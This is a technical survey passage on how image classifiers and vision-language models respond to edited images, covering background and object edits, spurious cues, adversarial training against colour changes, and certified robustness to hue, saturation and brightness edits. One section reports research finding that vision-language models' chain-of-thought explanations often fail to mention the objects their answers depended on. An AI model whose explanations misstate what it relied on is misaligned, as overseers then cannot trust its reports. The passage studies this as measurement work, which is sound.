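CLIP and ResNet-50 are about equally sensitive to background edits. CLIP seems more sensitive when accuracy on the reconstructions is left out, but almost a third of its drop appears before the background is edited. The rest of its drop is smaller than ResNet-50's, though slightly larger as a share of accuracy on the reconstructions (13.8% compared with 12.5%).

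This control covers only the background edits. Changing an animal's size also means erasing it and filling the hole, which can leave traces of its own. A matching control would erase the animal and paste it back at its original size.

### Letting language models choose the edits

ImageNet-E offers a fixed list of edits and requires an outline of every object. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses language to produce a wider range of changes. One model writes a caption for a photograph, such as one of huskies pulling a sled, and a language model changes a single part of the caption, such as "huskies" to "schnauzers". The change can affect the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture (from a photo to a painting, for example). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, reusing information about the original layout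 to keep the rest in place.

Prabhu and colleagues discard a caption if the new words are too close in meaning to the photograph's label or to the words they replace. They also use CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ as CLIP's embeddings of images and text, an edit from image $x$ and caption $c$ to $x'$ and $c'$ should satisfy

$$\frac{(E_I(x')-E_I(x))\cdot(E_T(c')-E_T(c))}{\|E_I(x')-E_I(x)\|\;\|E_T(c')-E_T(c)\|} > 0.2 .$$

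(The paper prints one minus this ratio, which would keep the mismatched edits and must be a slip.)

The 781 edited images come from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on the object's surroundings. The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly. For the "random word" images, a simpler program replaced one word of the caption at random.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
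|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructed | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word changed | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

Reconstruction had almost no effect, but this doesn't rule out the editor as a cause, because the editor alters a picture much less when no change is requested. The reconstructions had a Fréchet distance of 13.6 from the originals, compared with 55.4 for the LANCE images.

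The random-word images are a closer match, at 51.6. ResNet-50 lost only about 1 point on them, so poor image quality probably explains little of its 5.9-point drop on LANCE. CLIP lost 6.1 points on them and 8.0 on LANCE, so most of its drop did not require LANCE's more careful choice of edits. Random words also change a picture's content, so this comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of the traces left by the editor.

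The edited set also has a different mix of classes from the original set, because the filters accepted more edits for some classes than others. "Swimming cap", for example, had many edits and was one of the hardest classes. Such classes lower accuracy on the edited set even if the edits themselves cause no errors. Comparing each edited image with its own reconstruction would avoid this.

Background changes reduced the models' confidence most. People who judged whether the editor had made the requested change also gave these edits the lowest score, 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Some of the apparent sensitivity to backgrounds may therefore come from failed edits. Prabhu and colleagues did not test any Lp-robust models.

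### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

On ImageNet-E, the L2-trained ResNet-50 lost an average of 18.99 points of accuracy, compared with 15.72 for the ordinary one. Without the background optimised to cause errors, the averages fall to 16.9 and 14.1. The L2-trained network did better only when the background became simpler. Li and colleagues also put the animals on a leopard-print background, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 57.17% and the L2-trained network's to 25.05%.

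In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested 20 adversarially trained models, half L2-trained and half L∞-trained. One test used ImageNet-9, in which objects from nine broad classes appear on new backgrounds. In one set of images, each background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in another it comes from a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so pasting is unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy.

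An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the same class. A version trained with an L2 limit of 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten L2-trained models and five of the ten L∞-trained models lost more percentage points of accuracy than ordinary models did.

Moayeri and colleagues found supporting evidence in unedited photographs. ObjectNet contains pictures of household objects in unusual positions and places. Adversarially trained models did worse on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict, but they did not do worse than predicted on images with added noise or blur. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may account for only part of the difference.

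Their explanation starts with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$, with weights $\theta$. An attacker who can change the features by up to $\varepsilon$ in the Lp norm can raise the squared error to

$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

How far an attacker can move the prediction depends on the size of the model's weights. Suppose an animal's shape and its background predict the class equally well in the training data. An L2 attacker can move the prediction by $\varepsilon$ if all the weight is on shape, but by only $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\,\varepsilon \approx 0.71\varepsilon$ if half the weight is on each. Training against L2 attacks therefore favours a model that uses both.

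The effect of an L∞ attacker depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so sharing the weight does not help. Sharing helps only if the spurious feature varies over a larger range and therefore needs less weight to have the same influence. This fits the weaker effect in the L∞-trained models.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training against L∞ attacks can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In their theory and in experiments with synthetic data, this happened when the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the class. It also happened when the correlation was strong, if the legitimate feature was easier to learn. They did not test photographs.

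A spurious colour cue can also make a model look more robust. Moayeri and colleagues gave most images from five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a green one. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more closely, as long as the test images followed the same pattern.

### Tests of vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading cues in questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In one example, a person holding an umbrella may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the picture shows sunshine. Human reviewers accepted 194 such cases. For each, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored 30 or more points lower with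 the cue.

Ten images are too few to make this filter reliable. If a cue has no effect and a model is right half the time, the model would still score at least 30 points lower with the cue in about 13% of tests. With three independent models, at least one would do so in about a third of tests. Real models often make the same errors, which lowers this chance, but some of the 124 cues may still be harmless.

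Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of questions correctly on generated images with the cue, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 37.4%. On other questions from the same sources, the two models scored 85.5% and 78.8%. These gaps do not measure the effect of the cues, because the other questions differ in many ways. The images without the cue would be a fairer comparison, although they are new pictures rather than edits of the same scene.

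*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) edits real photographs and tests eight recent open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-38B. One model picks a small object, such as a backpack, and an image editor removes it. The researchers reject an edit if more than 20% of the pixels change, or if less than half of the changed area belongs to the object. After these checks and an earlier one, 35.5% of candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other remained.

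The researchers also ran the editor on 500 examples with an instruction to preserve the picture. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer.

| Order of response | Nothing removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing the object added 5.8 percentage points in both cases. When the model reasoned first, more than half of the raw figure came from processing that was supposed to change nothing. A changed answer isn't necessarily an error, because removing the object may have changed the correct answer.

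The same tests show that researchers cannot learn what a model relied on just by asking it. The tests measured the correlation between how far an edit shifted the answer probabilities and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. On one dataset, the correlation averaged 0.30 when models answered first and 0.20 when they reasoned first. On the other, it averaged 0.26 and 0.13. A small test with colour changes gave even lower averages, 0.14 and 0.09, but these are very uncertain.

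Some tasks require a model to notice an edit instead of ignoring it. *CompoSET* (2026) pairs pictures that differ in one detail, such as a colour or the number of objects, with matching captions. All 22 models tested, which process images and captions separately, scored at or below chance. A model that ignored colour could recognise repainted cars and still fail on CompoSET.

### When an edit changes something else

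Image editing models often change more than the property named in the instruction. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor also made the person muscular and changed her apparent gender. In *DLEBench* (2026), an editor had to turn a blue dustpan red, and an automated judge described the result as a large red shovel-like object. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that results can also depend on which synonym the instruction uses.

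One remedy, used in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), is to require enough change inside the target region and little outside it. This would catch an altered background but not a dustpan that became a shovel, since that change is inside the region. Human reviewers can check for such changes. In *SABRE* (2026), which changes the material of familiar objects, they check that the object has kept its form and that neighbouring objects are unchanged. *EditInspector* (2025) found that vision-language models were poor at judging edits, so they may not yet be able to replace human reviewers.

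Researchers can also account for traces left by the editor by processing both the edited and unedited images, instead of subtracting the reconstruction drop. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) redraws the unedited examples with the same image model that made the edits, so that both sets share its style.

The edit may also change the correct label. LANCE replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", which removed the space bar. Fifteen people who checked 50 LANCE images judged that the original label was still plausible 95% of the time. The remaining 5% matters because the drops in accuracy are small. ResNet-50 would normally label about 80% of those images correctly, so getting them all wrong would lower its accuracy by 4 points, about two thirds of its total drop. This is a worst case based on a small sample, but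 it shows that researchers need to check the labels of the images they score. In *RoboStressBench* (2026), annotators check the labels and update them when an edit changes the relevant evidence.

### Spurious features and legitimate evidence

A drop that remains after these checks shows that the edit affected the model, but not that the model used a spurious feature. An animal shrunk to 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture covers about as many pixels as a 50-by-50 square. The model is then likely to make errors whatever features it uses, because the picture shows the animal in less detail. A complex background can also hide the animal's outline.

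The simpler backgrounds in ImageNet-E give clearer evidence that a model relies on the background. They should make an animal easier to see, yet ResNet-50 lost 5.3 more points of accuracy on them than on the reconstructions, most likely because the original backgrounds had been helping it.

A change of colour can be irrelevant to a label or conflict with it. A seat belt is still a seat belt if its buckle changes from silver to gold, so a classifier that becomes less confident after this change is relying on something irrelevant. LANCE also produced a purple howler monkey. Howler monkeys are normally black, brown or blond, so a classifier that becomes less confident about a purple one is responding to a real conflict with the label. Asking people to name the edited object helps to tell these cases apart. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) compares people with vision-language models in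 this way, using textures that grow stronger over 20 steps.

The breed of dog in dog sled pictures is one of the best candidates for a spurious feature in LANCE. ResNet-50 became much less confident in the label when the breed changed, even to other breeds that commonly pull sleds, although the breed has no bearing on whether the picture shows a dog sled. The effect would have to recur across many photographs to show that the model generally relies on breed. Adding huskies to snowy scenes without a sled would test whether the breed also makes the network predict a sled that isn't there.

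Using a spurious feature is sometimes reasonable. An umbrella is reasonable evidence of rain if the sky is out of view, and becomes misleading only when the picture shows sunshine. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on images with misleading cues, which raised its accuracy on unfamiliar cues from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, perhaps because it had learned to rely less on cues that are usually right.

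## Training models to withstand colour changes

Adversarial training usually protects a model best against the kind of change used in training. Models trained against small pixel changes withstand slight tints fairly well, but many still misclassify images after large hue shifts or recolouring by Natural Color Fool. A defender can add colour changes to the training attacks or look for a training method that also protects against changes it doesn't include.

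### What general benchmarks show about colour

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests models on attacks they were not trained on. Its main score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight attacks, including artificial snow, wood-grain patterns and warping.

The benchmark's HSV colour attack is one of eleven extra attacks that do not count towards UA2. It converts an image to HSV, follows the model's gradients to change the HSV values, and applies a blur to smooth the search. Its medium limit is 0.03, which is a hue shift of about 11 degrees if hue runs from 0 to 1. That is far too little to make a red car green.

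Of the eight main attacks, Glitch is the closest to a colour attack. It greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Under Glitch, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.4% accurate and an L∞-trained version was 14.4% accurate. But people named the object in 80.2% of Glitch images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, so the attack sometimes hides the object as well as changing its colours.

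A model's UA2 score can also be a poor guide to how well it handles colour changes. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline because it gave ResNet-50 a UA2 score of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for L∞ training. Under ReColorAdv, however, L∞ training gives the higher accuracy. The table shows accuracy under this attack from two studies, the second of which is *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025).

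| Study | Images | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56.3% | 33.7% |

One likely reason is that the L∞ limit allows a stronger even tint. With a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps each. With the L2 limit of 0.5 in the 2025 study, an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or 2.3 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues used an L2 limit of 1 on CIFAR-10, which allows 4.6 steps, and the two kinds of training performed almost equally well. Chance may also contribute, since a second L2-trained model in the 2025 study scored 44.9%.

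*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that lead the RobustBench ranking also withstand colour changes. The study ranked the ten leading L∞ models for CIFAR-10 by accuracy under AutoAttack, and again under attacks that combine colour and other changes. The rank correlation was 0.36 or 0.38, depending on how the combined attack ordered the changes. With only ten models, correlations this low could be due to chance. The two versions of the combined attack also ranked the models very differently, with a correlation of 0.16, so the test cannot show which leading model handles colour best.

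The robust models with separate results for hue are less robust than today's best models. Four L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models that Hsiung and colleagues tested on hue alone scored 49.2% to 56.2% under AutoAttack, while the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scored 75.28%. That model may not share the four models' weakness to colour changes.

### Generalised adversarial training

Hsiung and colleagues developed generalised adversarial training (GAT), a defence that further trains an L∞-trained model on images altered in six ways at once.

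| Change | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any turn of the colour wheel, from −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 added to RGB values between 0 and 1 |
| Contrast | RGB values multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation of the image | −10° to 10° |
| Separate pixel changes (L∞) | Up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet |

Each colour change has a single setting for the whole image, such as the angle of the hue shift. The attack starts from a random setting and improves it using the model's gradients. For change $k$, with setting $\delta_k$ and a permitted range from $a_k$ to $b_k$, each step is

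$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[a_k,b_k]}\Big(\delta_k^t + \eta_k\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(F(A_k(x;\delta_k^t)),y)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta_k = \frac{2.5\,(b_k-a_k)}{2T}.$$

Here $A_k$ applies the change, $L$ is the model's loss and $T$ is the number of steps, which is 7 in training and 10 in testing. The sign of the gradient determines whether the setting goes up or down, and "clip" keeps it within the range. Every step is the same size, which is 45 degrees for hue in testing.

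The order of the changes also affects the result. If a pixel has a value of 0.5, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, but multiplying first gives 0.85. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so the attack searches for a damaging one instead of trying them all.

It keeps a table $Z$, in which the entry $z_{ij}$ is the weight given to change $j$ at position $i$ in the sequence. At each position, the attack applies all the changes separately and blends the results according to these weights. It then uses the loss on the final blended image to update the table:

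$$Z^t = S\Big(\exp\Big(Z^{t-1} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z^{t-1}}\Big)\Big)$$

A change that raises the loss at a given position gains weight at that position. The function $S$ rescales the table until every row and column sums to 1, and a standard assignment algorithm turns the weights into a single order.

### Results on single and combined changes

The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks as percentages. "Five changes" means hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and "six changes" adds separate pixel changes. For attacks with more than one change, the attacker searched for the worst order in which to apply them.

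| Images and training | Clean | Hue | Hue, saturation and pixels | Five changes | Six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 87.0 | 70.8 | 30.8 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT with random order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 39.9 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT with searched order | 82.1 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
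| ImageNet, L∞ | 62.4 | 38.1 | 13.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, GAT with random order | 60.0 | 51.0 | 19.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

GAT helps against combinations of changes. On ImageNet, the network trained with GAT is almost twice as accurate under the five changes as the ordinary network, and more than four times as accurate as the L∞-trained one.

Against hue changes alone, however, GAT is no more accurate than ordinary training. Hue changes made the ImageNet GAT model misclassify 17.7% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 34.3% for the ordinary model and 39.9% for the L∞-trained one. But the GAT model's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 16 points lower than the ordinary model's, which cancels out its advantage.

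GAT also protects less well against small pixel changes than L∞ training does. Under AutoAttack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.2% for the L∞-trained model, 38.7% for GAT with random order and 41.9% for GAT with searched order. On ImageNet, it was 28.9% for the L∞-trained model and 20.9% for GAT.

Searching for the worst order of changes helps the attacker much more than it helps the defender. The search reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under the five changes from 59.7% to 44.2%, but using it in training instead of a random order raised GAT's accuracy only from 66.0% to 66.6%. An L∞-trained ImageNet model mislabelled 72.3% of the photographs it had originally labelled correctly when the hue change came before the pixel change and 64.6% when it came after, probably because recolouring disturbs noise designed for the original colours.

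### How thorough the hue search was

These hue results look much better than those from Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-shift attack, which reduced an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 8.4%. Both attacks can shift the hue through the full colour wheel, but the hue-shift attack tried up to 1,000 combinations of hue and saturation for each image. A run of the gradient search takes only ten steps of 45 degrees and can miss a damaging hue between them. It can also get stuck, since a model's loss may rise and fall several times around the wheel.

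The hue-shift attack also allows much larger changes in saturation. GAT's 81.2% under hue changes is therefore not comparable with the 69.1% that Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-augmented network scored under their attack. Running the hue-shift attack on a GAT model would give a fairer comparison.

The tests used the same six changes and ranges as the training. They show that GAT improves resistance to those changes, but not whether it helps against an attack that recolours regions separately or takes its colours from real photographs.

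### Training on random colour changes

Random changes gave a large part of GAT's benefit without a search for the worst colour. Hsiung and colleagues applied random changes, in random order, to a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set. They then ran pixel-based adversarial training on this copy, starting from a TRADES model. The table compares the results, which come from a larger network than the earlier ones.

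| Training | Clean | Five changes | Six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| TRADES, then random changes | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT with random order | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

Training on random changes gave about two thirds of GAT's improvement against the five changes and a little under half against all six, without reducing clean accuracy. It might help more if the program drew new changes on each pass through the data, as Hosseini and Poovendran did. This comparison used only small images, so random changes may be more or less useful on ImageNet. Training an ImageNet model with GAT took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

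The range of colours in the training images also matters. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ResNet-50 networks trained on images with masks in particular colour schemes. A network trained on one scheme was easier to fool with masks in two other schemes. Training on two schemes helped, but every network did worse on a third scheme that was not in its training data.

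The best of these networks, trained on two colour schemes and a random selection of masks, outperformed the others by 18% on masks whose settings were all new. The networks became more robust to the masks' shapes than to new colours. A mask does not recolour the object itself, so this is only indirect evidence about recolouring attacks, but it supports training on the whole colour wheel instead of a few hues.

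### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, does not use a list of colour changes. Laidlaw and colleagues let the training attack change an image in any way that stays within a limit on LPIPS distance. To calculate this distance, a program passes both images through a neural network, normalises the activations in each layer and joins them into one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is

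$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\|_2.$$

PAT works like ordinary adversarial training, with the limit $d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon$ in place of an Lp bound. When searching for a training attack, it adds a penalty of $\lambda\max(0,\,d(x,\tilde{x})-\varepsilon)$, which is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. It uses a penalty because the distance depends on the whole image, so limiting each pixel separately would not enforce the limit. Some training images still end up slightly beyond the limit.

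PAT can measure the distance with the network it is training or with a separate one, AlexNet. The table compares both versions with other ResNet-50 models. The figures are percentages. Only the model in the third row was trained on ReColorAdv.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.4 | 89.1 | 2.4 |
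| L∞ | 86.8 | 54.5 | 81.7 | 37.5 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 45.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 67.5 | 75.7 | 40.8 |

PAT protects against ReColorAdv better than L∞ training does on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, it also beats training on ReColorAdv itself. On the larger photographs in ImageNet-100, however, training on ReColorAdv is far better and does not reduce clean accuracy. But training on ReColorAdv gives almost no protection against small pixel changes. Under L∞ attacks, the model trained on ReColorAdv scored 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 30.2% and 45.0% for PAT using its own network.

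Compared with L∞ training in the same study, PAT with its own network lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 points on ImageNet-100. GAT lowered it by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on the full ImageNet. The losses are similar on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet results use different datasets, so these figures do not show that either method loses less accuracy overall.

PAT's protection does not extend to large changes of hue. When Hsiung and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models by changing only hue, the two PAT models mislabelled 23.0% and 27.7% of the images they had originally classified correctly, compared with 19.3% for an L∞-trained model and 14.4% for an ordinary one. PAT's limit is meant to exclude changes that people can easily see, so its training attacks probably include few large colour changes.

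An attacker can still find images within a perceptual limit that fool a PAT model. Laidlaw and colleagues built a stronger attack that searches the LPIPS range directly, and it reduced the accuracy of PAT with its own network to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. That attack can combine colour, shape and pixel changes, so these figures do not measure colour robustness alone. They do show that a model that resists ReColorAdv may not resist other changes of a similar perceptual size.

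### Penalising changes in the model's scores

More recent work suggests that a model can become resistant to small colour changes without training on them. Dai and colleagues added a training penalty for large differences between a model's scores for a clean image and its altered version.

They based this on a bound for the gap between a model's average losses under two attacks. Let $s_1(x_i)$ be the greatest Euclidean distance that the first attack can move the class scores of image $x_i$, and $s_2(x_i)$ the same for the second attack. Then, with high probability,

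$$L_1-L_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(s_1(x_i)+s_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows. The bound is small only if the scores stay steady under both attacks. Training against pixel changes directly reduces only one of the two terms, so the result does not guarantee protection from colour changes. Such training may also make the scores steadier under recolouring, but this has to be tested experimentally.

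The table shows accuracy in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests for models trained on pixel attacks but never on ReColorAdv. The adversarial penalty compares scores for clean and attacked images, while the noise penalties compare scores for clean images and images with random noise.

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L∞ pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1% | 33.7% | 29.4% |
| L2 with adversarial penalty | 89.6% | 51.0% | 34.2% |
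| L2 with uniform noise penalty | 88.3% | 60.2% | 27.4% |
| L∞ | 85.5% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| L∞ with adversarial penalty | 83.2% | 61.0% | 51.5% |
| L∞ with Gaussian noise penalty | 80.7% | 70.5% | 46.1% |

The noise penalties gave the best results under ReColorAdv, even though random noise contains no deliberate recolouring. With L∞ training, the Gaussian noise penalty raised accuracy by 14 points under the colour attack but lowered it by about 5 points both on clean images and under pixel attacks.

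Dai and colleagues also studied a defender who learns about new attacks one at a time. They first trained a model against L2 attacks, then updated it for the spatial attack StAdv, L∞ attacks and finally ReColorAdv. When each update used only the newest attack and no penalty, the final update raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 63.5% to 69.0%. But accuracy fell from 41.6% to 29.6% under L∞ attacks and from 11.2% to 3.9% under StAdv.

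A version that kept training on the earlier attacks and used the adversarial penalty avoided most of this loss. Its accuracy under ReColorAdv was already 72.2% before it trained on any colour attack, and rose only to 72.4% afterwards. Its accuracy under L∞ attacks stayed at about 36%.

These figures may be somewhat too high because the colour attack ran for only 20 steps, compared with 300 in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests. ReColorAdv also makes fairly small colour changes, so the results do not show that a score penalty would protect a model against a large one, such as a 180-degree rotation of hue.

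### Cleaning the image or changing the network

Input purification tries to remove an attack from an image before the classifier sees it. Many purifiers look for noise, but a smooth recolouring contains little of it. If an attack turns a red car green, the result still looks like an ordinary car, so nothing obvious in the image would lead a purifier to change it back.

Tests of a purifier should let the attacker plan for it. Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark requires that attackers be able to compute gradients through a defence. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Natural Color Fool greatly increased the errors of HGD, a noise-removing network, even though the attacker did not plan for that defence. Greyscale conversion barely helped against ReColorAdv in a test where the attacker did plan for it.

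Researchers can also change the network's design. In *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) search automatically for designs that withstand several kinds of attack, including hue and saturation changes and combinations of them. They describe each design with 32 numbers that represent how its parts connect and what each connection does. Testing every design under every attack would take too long, so they merge tests that give similar results and train a second model to predict how robust a design will be. The attacks use the gradients of the network under test, so they adapt to each design.

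A colour-equivariant network builds hue into its structure. When the hue of an image shifts by certain fixed amounts, the network's internal features shift in a predictable way, and a later layer can combine them so that the final answer stays the same. A simple way to get the same effect from an existing classifier $F$ is to average its scores over $n$ evenly spaced hues:

$$\bar{F}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}F(R_{k/n}\,x),$$

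where $R_{k/n}$ turns the hue by $k/n$ of the colour wheel. With $n=4$, a quarter turn only changes the order of the four terms, so the average does not change. An attacker who knows the design can instead try a turn of 45 degrees, change the saturation or recolour one region at a time. The averaged classifier also loses information when colour is part of the evidence for a label, as it is for a lemon and an orange.

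## Proving that a colour change cannot alter the prediction

Averaging a classifier's scores over a few hues protects it only against certain fixed hue rotations. A certificate guarantees the same prediction for every setting in a continuous range. Testing individual settings can't guarantee this, because even if an attack fails at hue shifts of 30 and 30.0001 degrees, some shift in between might still succeed. To prove this guarantee, which holds however the attacker searches the range, researchers need an exact formula for the edit.

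### Why a shared change is easier to certify

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with values 0.6 and 0.3, and a linear classifier gives them the weights 1 and −1. Its margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the label changes if the margin falls below zero. A brightness shift $b$ adds the same amount to both pixels:

$$(0.6+b)-(0.3+b) = 0.3.$$

A shared shift of up to 0.2 in either direction leaves the margin at 0.3. If the attacker may change each pixel separately by up to 0.2, the first can fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and the second can rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which gives a margin of −0.1 and changes the prediction. The prediction is therefore safe from every permitted brightness shift, but nobody can certify it for the whole box of separate pixel changes.

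A certificate for the box would also cover the brightness shifts, since the box contains them. But changing the brightness of a CIFAR-10 image moves it along a single line in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the smallest box around that line also contains many noisy pictures that no brightness change can produce. If the classifier gets even one of these wrong, the proof fails. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, call these failures false alarms.

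### Colour edits as extra layers

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, keep the pixels tied together by building the edit into the network. Their method, Semantify-NN, puts an extra layer in front of the classifier. The input is now the colour setting $\epsilon$, and the photograph $x$ supplies fixed numbers inside the layer. If $g_x(\epsilon)$ is the edited photograph, $f_j$ the score for class $j$ and $c$ the original prediction, the task is to find the largest $\delta$ for which

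$$\min_{|\epsilon|\le\delta}\;\min_{j\ne c}\;\big(f_c(g_x(\epsilon))-f_j(g_x(\epsilon))\big) > 0.$$

The extra layer consists of ReLU units, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets existing verification programs handle it. With $\sigma_i(z)=\max(z-i,0)$, a contrast change $\epsilon_c$ and a brightness change $\epsilon_b$ turn a pixel value $x$ into

$$\sigma_0\big((1+\epsilon_c)x+\epsilon_b\big)-\sigma_1\big((1+\epsilon_c)x+\epsilon_b\big).$$

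The first term replaces negative values with 0, and the second subtracts any excess over 1. A pixel at 0.9 with a brightness change of 0.3 becomes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, the same value an image editor would produce.

For hue, Mohapatra and colleagues use HSL, a relative of HSV in which lightness is halfway between a pixel's largest and smallest RGB values. They measure hue from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees. If $m$ is the pixel's smallest RGB value and $d$ the gap between its largest and smallest, the new red value is $m+d\,\phi_R(h)$, where

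$$\phi_R(h) = 1-\sigma_1(h)+\sigma_2(h)+\sigma_4(h)-\sigma_5(h).$$

The red car from the colour table has $m=0.2$ and $d=0.6$. At hue 0, $\phi_R$ is 1 and the red value is 0.8. At hue 2, a third of the way around the wheel, $\phi_R$ is 0 and the red value is 0.2. Green and blue have similar formulas, and the three values at hue 2 give the colour of the green car.

A saturation change moves each channel towards or away from the pixel's lightness $l$. For red,

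$$R' = l+\frac{R-l}{s}\,\big(\sigma_0(s+\epsilon_s)-\sigma_1(s+\epsilon_s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the original saturation and the bracket keeps the new one between 0 and 1. Halving the red car's HSL saturation from 0.6 to 0.3 changes its RGB values from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.65, 0.35, 0.35).

### Passing bounds through the network

The verification program starts with a range of colour settings and calculates upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. It replaces each ReLU curve with a straight line above it and another below it, because straight lines are easy to combine. In the last layer, it compares the lowest possible score for the original class with the highest possible scores for the others. If the original class's lowest score is higher than all of these, the prediction is certified for the whole range. Otherwise, the prediction may still hold throughout the range,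 but the bounds may be too loose to prove it.

Splitting the range tightens the bounds. Suppose a unit's input can be anything from −1 to 1. At an input of 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.5 because it rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. If the program handles the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 separately, the ReLU is a straight line on each, and the error disappears. Errors like this build up over many layers, so even a few splits can help considerably.

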